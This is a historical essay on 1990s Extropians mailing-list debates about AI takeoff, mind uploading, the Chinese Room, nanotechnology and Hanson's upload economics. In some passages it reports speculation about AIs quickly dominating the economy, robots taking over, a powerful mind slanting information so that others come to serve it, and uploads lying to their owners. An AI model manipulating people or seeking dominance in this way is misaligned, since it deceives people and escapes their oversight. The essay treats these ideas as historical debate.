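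In a message of 26 July headed "Enslaved AIs", fnerd gave the clearest statement that the change would be quick. He and Metzger had been discussing whether people could produce obedient machines by copying AIs and culling the ones they didn't like. Both thought humans or their successors might find a way, but fnerd thought there would be too little time between the first AI of about human ability and the point at which AIs dominated the economy. He argued that by the time anyone had written the software, suitable computers would probably exist in large numbers, and that as soon as someone put a copy on a public file server, "it's all over."

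Moravec's chapter gives some support for the part about hardware. He expected factory supercomputers to reach 100 million MIPS, about ten times his estimate for the brain, in 2025. He didn't expect the first robots with human-level reasoning until at least five years later. The right software could therefore spread very quickly once it existed. But fnerd went straight from many copies to economic dominance without discussing how long the copies would need to learn trades, acquire property or build robots. He also didn't say whether his "too short" meant weeks or years.

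His argument is the nearest thing in these digests to a fast takeoff, but it lacks the central step of machines becoming more intelligent. It relies only on making many copies of a machine of roughly human ability. Moravec did describe intelligence feeding on itself, but he put the Exes' expansion from 2100 onwards, at least sixty years after his first human-class robots. In his "easiest future", the robots take over as soon as they can, but he gives no other timetable. None of these messages contains Vinge's picture of a world transformed within days or months.

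## Uploading and nanotechnology on the list and in its magazine

McCluskey's hope of uploading before anyone built a harmful AI depended partly on how large a computer an uploaded person would need. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, estimated in "Uploading Consciousness" (*Extropy* 11, 1993) that the computer would need about 10^18 bits of memory and 10^16 operations per second.

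Synapses are the junctions where nerve cells pass signals to each other. If a brain has 10^15 of them, a high estimate, Merkle's memory figure allows 1,000 bits to describe each synapse (10^15 × 1,000 = 10^18), and his speed figure allows ten operations per second to update each one (10^15 × 10 = 10^16).

Moravec's estimates were about a thousand times lower than Merkle's, a gap of some 15 years of progress at the usual rate of doubling. In the chapter he posted in the Extropians Digest of 27 July, he put a brain at under 10^15 bits, and his estimate from the retina came to about 10^13 operations per second. The two men may have been measuring different things. Moravec asked how much computing would do the brain's work, and a good engineer might do that work with less computing than the brain uses. Copying a brain without understanding it may take more, because the copier can't safely leave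 anything out.

*Extropy* had already published a gloomier article about what would happen to people inside a computer, Moravec's "Pigs in Cyberspace". It appeared in issue 10, in March 1993, directly after More's editorial according to the contents list in Neural's *Extropy n.2*. Moravec argued that human-like minds would lose out to other minds in a computed world. A person living there would still want a body and familiar surroundings, and simulating them would take computing power that a mind designed for that world could use for thought. People could compete by removing whatever slowed them down, but Moravec thought the result could "in no sense be considered any longer human". Filiss quotes this passage in *Uploading*, an essay hostile to the whole idea.

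In his July chapter, Moravec described how a competing mind that understood others better might offer its neighbours useful information, slanted so that they gradually came to serve its purposes. He expected the more powerful mind to win almost every time. His prediction assumes that slow minds can't keep what they own. If others respected their property, uploaded people with enough computing power could stay as inefficient as they liked.

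### The argument over Searle's Chinese Room

In late July, members argued about whether a program could have a mind. Searle had published his best-known argument against this in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which are sensible answers, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer also only follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program could never be enough for understanding.

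An upload would be a running program. If Searle was right that running a program is not enough to produce a mind, the upload might talk exactly like the original person and say that the procedure had worked, even though that person had not survived.

Metzger answered that the man was not the whole system, and that nobody says people lack consciousness because their individual neurons don't experience it. Steve Witham, who signed himself fnerd, complained that Searle was treating the limits of his own imagination as proof.

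Searle also distinguished between simulation and reality, and a simulated hurricane isn't a hurricane. In the Extropians Digest of 27 July, McCandlish quoted an unnamed member who asked whether simulating the addition of 2 and 2 was any different from really adding them. McCandlish thought it was. He could make an animation of a calculator "adding" 2 and 2 and draw a 4 in the last frame, but the calculator in the film would have computed nothing, because he would have supplied the answer himself.

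McCandlish was right about the animation, but it is a poor comparison for an upload. His film shows 4 whatever anyone asks, while a program that adds can also answer 3 + 5. An upload would have to respond to questions and events that nobody had foreseen, so it would be much more like the program. That doesn't prove it would be conscious. Anything that reliably gets from the numbers to the right answer is adding, but a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane, because it doesn't move air and water. The members who attacked Searle mostly assumed that a mind was like addition, which was the point in dispute.

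Ray Cromwell, an engineering student, tried to supply the missing argument. He wrote that physics explains chemistry and chemistry explains biology, so a neuron is a machine and a computer can simulate it. Anyone who thought the mind was an exception would have to believe in something supernatural. Tim Starr, who edited a libertarian newsletter and was almost alone in defending Searle, replied that the mind might be natural without being mechanical. It seemed to have a location but no size, he argued, whereas physicists studied things that take up space. Anton Sherwood asked him whether potential energy takes up space, which was a good reply because physicists study potential energy.

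Finney put a harder case to Starr in the Extropians Digest of 1 August, crediting it to "Richard Hoagland", probably meaning the philosopher John Haugeland. In it, the chemicals that carry signals between a Chinese woman's neurons stop working. A very fast "demon" runs from neuron to neuron, setting off each one exactly as the chemicals would have, and she walks and talks normally. Finney recalled that Searle had accepted she would be conscious. Finney found this surprising because the demon seemed to do the same job as the man in Searle's Chinese room.

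Starr agreed with Searle. He wrote that we know brains somehow cause consciousness, but since we don't know how, we don't know how anything else could. His answer is consistent, because the woman still has all her neurons. But it's hard to see where he would have drawn the line. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) considers two ways to upload, replacing the brain part by part or scanning it and loading the result into a computer. If a demon can do the chemicals' job, a device might do one neuron's job, and then the next. Starr would have to say at what point her mind disappears, although her behaviour never changes, or admit that he didn't know.

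Sherwood preferred a practical test. He couldn't distinguish the Chinese Room from Metzger's mailbox, so if both behaved like a person's mailbox, he had to assume that both were conscious. A week later he asked why anyone should care about unconscious imitations of people if nobody could detect them. His test is a sensible way to decide how to treat an existing upload, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to become one. That person wants to know whether there will be any experience afterwards, which Sherwood thought outsiders could never observe.

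### Bearings, printers and the bush robot

Members who hoped to upload often expected nanotechnology to make it possible. In December 1993, *Wired* magazine described a robot arm of about four million atoms that Merkle and Drexler were designing. In *Nanotech*, Platt (1993) calculated that more than 62 billion such arms would fit on a square inch, so each would occupy a square about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across. Such arms could in principle build more arms. In *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing*, Szabo (1994) described Drexler's argument that they would do so quickly because such small parts can move at very high frequencies.

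Machines with moving parts need bearings, which let one part slide or turn against another without much friction. James Donald, a list member, had evidently criticised Drexler's ideas about them. In mid-July he complained that Drexler had misrepresented his claims and called him an ignorant bluffer. Metzger replied in the Extropians Digest of 17 July that Drexler was "100% on target" and had spent years on the subject, and that Donald showed no sign of understanding it. Metzger's reply contains neither side's technical argument and relies entirely on Drexler's expertise.

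Later evidence supports Drexler on at least one point. The Foresight Institute (2000), a group that promotes nanotechnology, published Hall's report that two researchers had made a low-friction sliding bearing from nested carbon nanotubes. A commentary in *Science* noted that Drexler had foreseen the technique. But one bearing doesn't show that a whole factory would work, and Donald may have objected to something else.

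Another dispute was about where people would make things. Moravec wrote in his chapter that people could have almost anything, perhaps even food or housing, made on the spot. Hanson replied in the Extropians Digest of 26 July that members had just had a long discussion, now missing, about whether nanotechnology would make production local, without reaching a clear answer. Moravec pointed out that printing had once required large central presses and now people had laser printers. Colleagues in the next laboratory were already making solid objects from computer designs, which he compared to printing in three dimensions.

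In 1996 someone on the list claimed that molecular manufacturing would make almost anything cheaper to produce locally than to transport. Hanson told him to defend the claim, and argued that much of a product's cost comes from inventing it, retooling for it and selling it. Home manufacture doesn't remove those costs, so even with a perfect machine in every house, people would still depend on others for designs.

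In July 1993, Cromwell wrote that he expected robots and nanotechnology to make goods as easy to copy as information. He still wanted designers to be paid, and suggested that people would refuse to trade with anyone who secretly shared designs. Rebecca Crowley, who worked on compilers, expected very high prices for prototypes and almost none for copies. Since nobody could earn a living by repetition, she also hoped for more leisure.

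Moravec was "not a strong believer in free-swimming nanotech", which would include cell-repair machines. He proposed a "bush robot" instead. Its arms would branch into smaller arms and then ever smaller fingers, as far as technology allowed. Eventually it might have a trillion fingers, each about a thousandth of a millimetre in size and able to move single atoms. If every branch split in two, reaching a trillion would take about forty rounds of splitting.

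This design is attractive because it would be useful even if it only partly succeeded. A robot whose fingers never became small enough to handle atoms could still assemble larger components, as termites build a nest, though another industry would have to make those components. A free-swimming machine that is too large or clumsy to repair a cell is much less useful.

### Faster computers and brain scans

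J. Storrs Hall's "Nanocomputers: 21st Century Hypercomputing" appeared in the same issue of *Extropy* as "Pigs in Cyberspace". Manufacturing at the atomic scale would help computing because smaller parts can switch faster and many more of them fit in the same space. If machines could also build the computers cheaply, people could afford to run a brain simulation long before they could with conventional chips.

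Hanson (1992), in *Lillipution Uploads*, suggested that an upload on a desktop computer might run many millions of times faster than a person. He noted that such a fast mind would find an ordinary body frustrating. Smaller bodies can move faster, so Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, considered a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall. Using Drexler's designs for tiny mechanical computers, and assuming that a brain needs 10^15 bits and 10^15 instructions per second, he calculated that the brain simulation would fit inside the body's head. The upload would think and move about 260 times faster than a person and use 16 watts, enough to make its body glow in air. An artificial sun timed to match this speed would rise every five and a half minutes.

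Scanning, the other half of the problem, requires taking a brain apart and recording its cells, their states and their connections. A single instrument that recorded one synapse per second would need about 32 million years to record 10^15 of them. A trillion instruments, as many as Moravec's robot has fingers, would need 17 minutes. Atomic manufacture could therefore supply both the scanner and the computer. It wouldn't provide a good model of how a neuron's behaviour changes with its inputs, and without one the recorded brain would only be stored data.

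Members also worried about what so many small machines might do. In mid-July, Elias Israel, a software engineer, asked how anyone could trust programs to control powerful computers floating through living tissue. Szabo replied that any one machine could do little harm, that cells are robust, and that people could test repair machines in other mammals first. He added that doctors were already using viruses for gene therapy without any software to check for errors. His reply is fair for isolated faults but less reassuring about a design error that every machine shares.

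Szabo also made the clearest objection to the idea that all this would happen soon. In the Extropians Digest of 9 August, he wrote that Drexler's nanotechnology described "what may be possible many decades from now". He complained that people who promised it soon were helping environmentalists who wanted to ban chlorine, because the environmentalists could say that replacements were coming. He also wrote that "grey goo", self-copying machines that consume everything around them, was beginning to look like a non-problem. The following year, his essay *Theoretical Applied Science* defended the study of such machines as a way to find the limits of what is possible, rather than to predict products for the next decade. By 2026, molecular technology had advanced a great deal, but nobody had built Drexler's self-copying assembler.

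Hanson thought that the later nanotechnology arrived, the less abrupt its arrival would be, because ordinary manufacturing would have more time to catch up. He made one exception for the case where engineers designed thousands of devices before anyone could build them, because the first working assembler could then start making them all immediately.

### Wormholes and automated police

Price's essay on wormholes went much further into the future. A wormhole is a hypothetical tunnel between distant places, and Price supposed that engineers after the Singularity could hold one open. They would keep one end at home and send the other to a star on a ship travelling at nearly the speed of light. Time passes more slowly on a ship that fast, so a trip that took 100 years as measured from Earth might take only one year on board. After waiting about a year, someone at home could walk through the tunnel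 and step out at the star. Contact with other civilisations would follow once such tunnels had spread far enough, and Price called this the "post-Singularity phase change".

In 1994, *Extropy* 12 returned to the dangers of nanotechnology with a forum on "nanarchy", meaning law enforcement by machines without human control. Filiss lists it under Drexler's name with the title "Automated police & defense". The idea is appealing if dangerous machines can copy themselves faster than people can react, but police that fast would also act too quickly for anyone to correct them, so their designers would have to get the rules right the first time. Moravec, by contrast, had expected people to have time to tune the laws built into his robot companies. No surviving message shows that the forum grew out of a discussion on the list.

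### If uploads come first

Hanson's "If Uploads Come First", in *Extropy* 13, grew partly out of the list. In his acknowledgements he thanked members including Krieger, Metzger, Merkle and Witham for earlier discussions, many of which, he wrote, had taken place on the list. Vinge, Moravec, More, Finney, Price and Szabo, among others, commented on drafts.

He assumed that designing an intelligent machine would be harder than copying a brain. He compared uploading to moving a program to a new type of computer, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding how the program works. After nine years in AI research he thought this quite likely, though he admitted that many of his colleagues disagreed.

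Hanson thought the most important difference between an upload and a person was that an upload could copy itself. He gave the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more of her. A lender offers to pay for a copy's brain and body, and the copy will repay the loan from her wages. She needs $5,000 a year for power and maintenance and $10,000 for the loan. If contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, another copy is worth making, and copying continues until wages fall to about $15,000. Even if most lawyers refuse to copy themselves, a few willing ones are enough to cause this, and one lawyer's copies might end up doing a large share of all contract work.

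This would also change what people wanted. Uploads who valued life even when it was hard would accept lower wages and leave more copies. Those who copied themselves recklessly would multiply at first but run out of money, so Hanson didn't expect everyone to become as poor as possible. He thought uploads would come to see the death of a recent copy much as people see being too drunk to remember a party.

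Some of the July discussion was about copies forced to work. O'Connell imagined a man who filled "a whole dungeon" with copies of himself and forced them to do the work he disliked. He thought ordinary people could never compete with workers who cost nothing. He usually hated attempts to save people from themselves, but in this case he wanted bounty hunters to free the copies. Swank doubted McCluskey's claim that uploads would clearly refuse to be slaves. He described a poor man with a fatal illness who is uploaded into a luxurious virtual world, where he spends a few minutes a day operating someone's household robot. If he misbehaves, the owner deletes him. Swank admitted that the man would think faster than his owner and have every reason to lie.

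Hanson worried that thieves might steal a single copy of an upload and torture millions of duplicates into working, so he thought uploads might want skulls that destroyed their contents when anyone broke in. He was less worried about a revolt. Short people could plot to kill tall people, he wrote, but they don't, because they live among them and have tall friends. He therefore wanted uploads to live and trade with everyone else rather than settle separately. One weakness in the comparison is that short and tall people live at the same speed. It would be hard to stay friends with an upload who experienced most of a year in a single day.

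He opposed attempts to delay uploading because computers would keep improving in the meantime. The first uploads could then copy themselves more cheaply and run faster, which would make the change more sudden and give them a larger advantage. This argument holds only if the attempts slow brain science but not computer hardware.

Total wealth would rise even as wages fell, so Hanson again advised people to own a share of whatever might replace them. He had become more willing to consider what happened to those who owned no share. In July he had been sure that most of the list would reject Moravec's "socialism", but now he told politicians that, if they had to act, they should tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of banning the technology. He noted in a footnote that, if each copy counted as a person, this would mean taxing the poor to pay the relatively rich.
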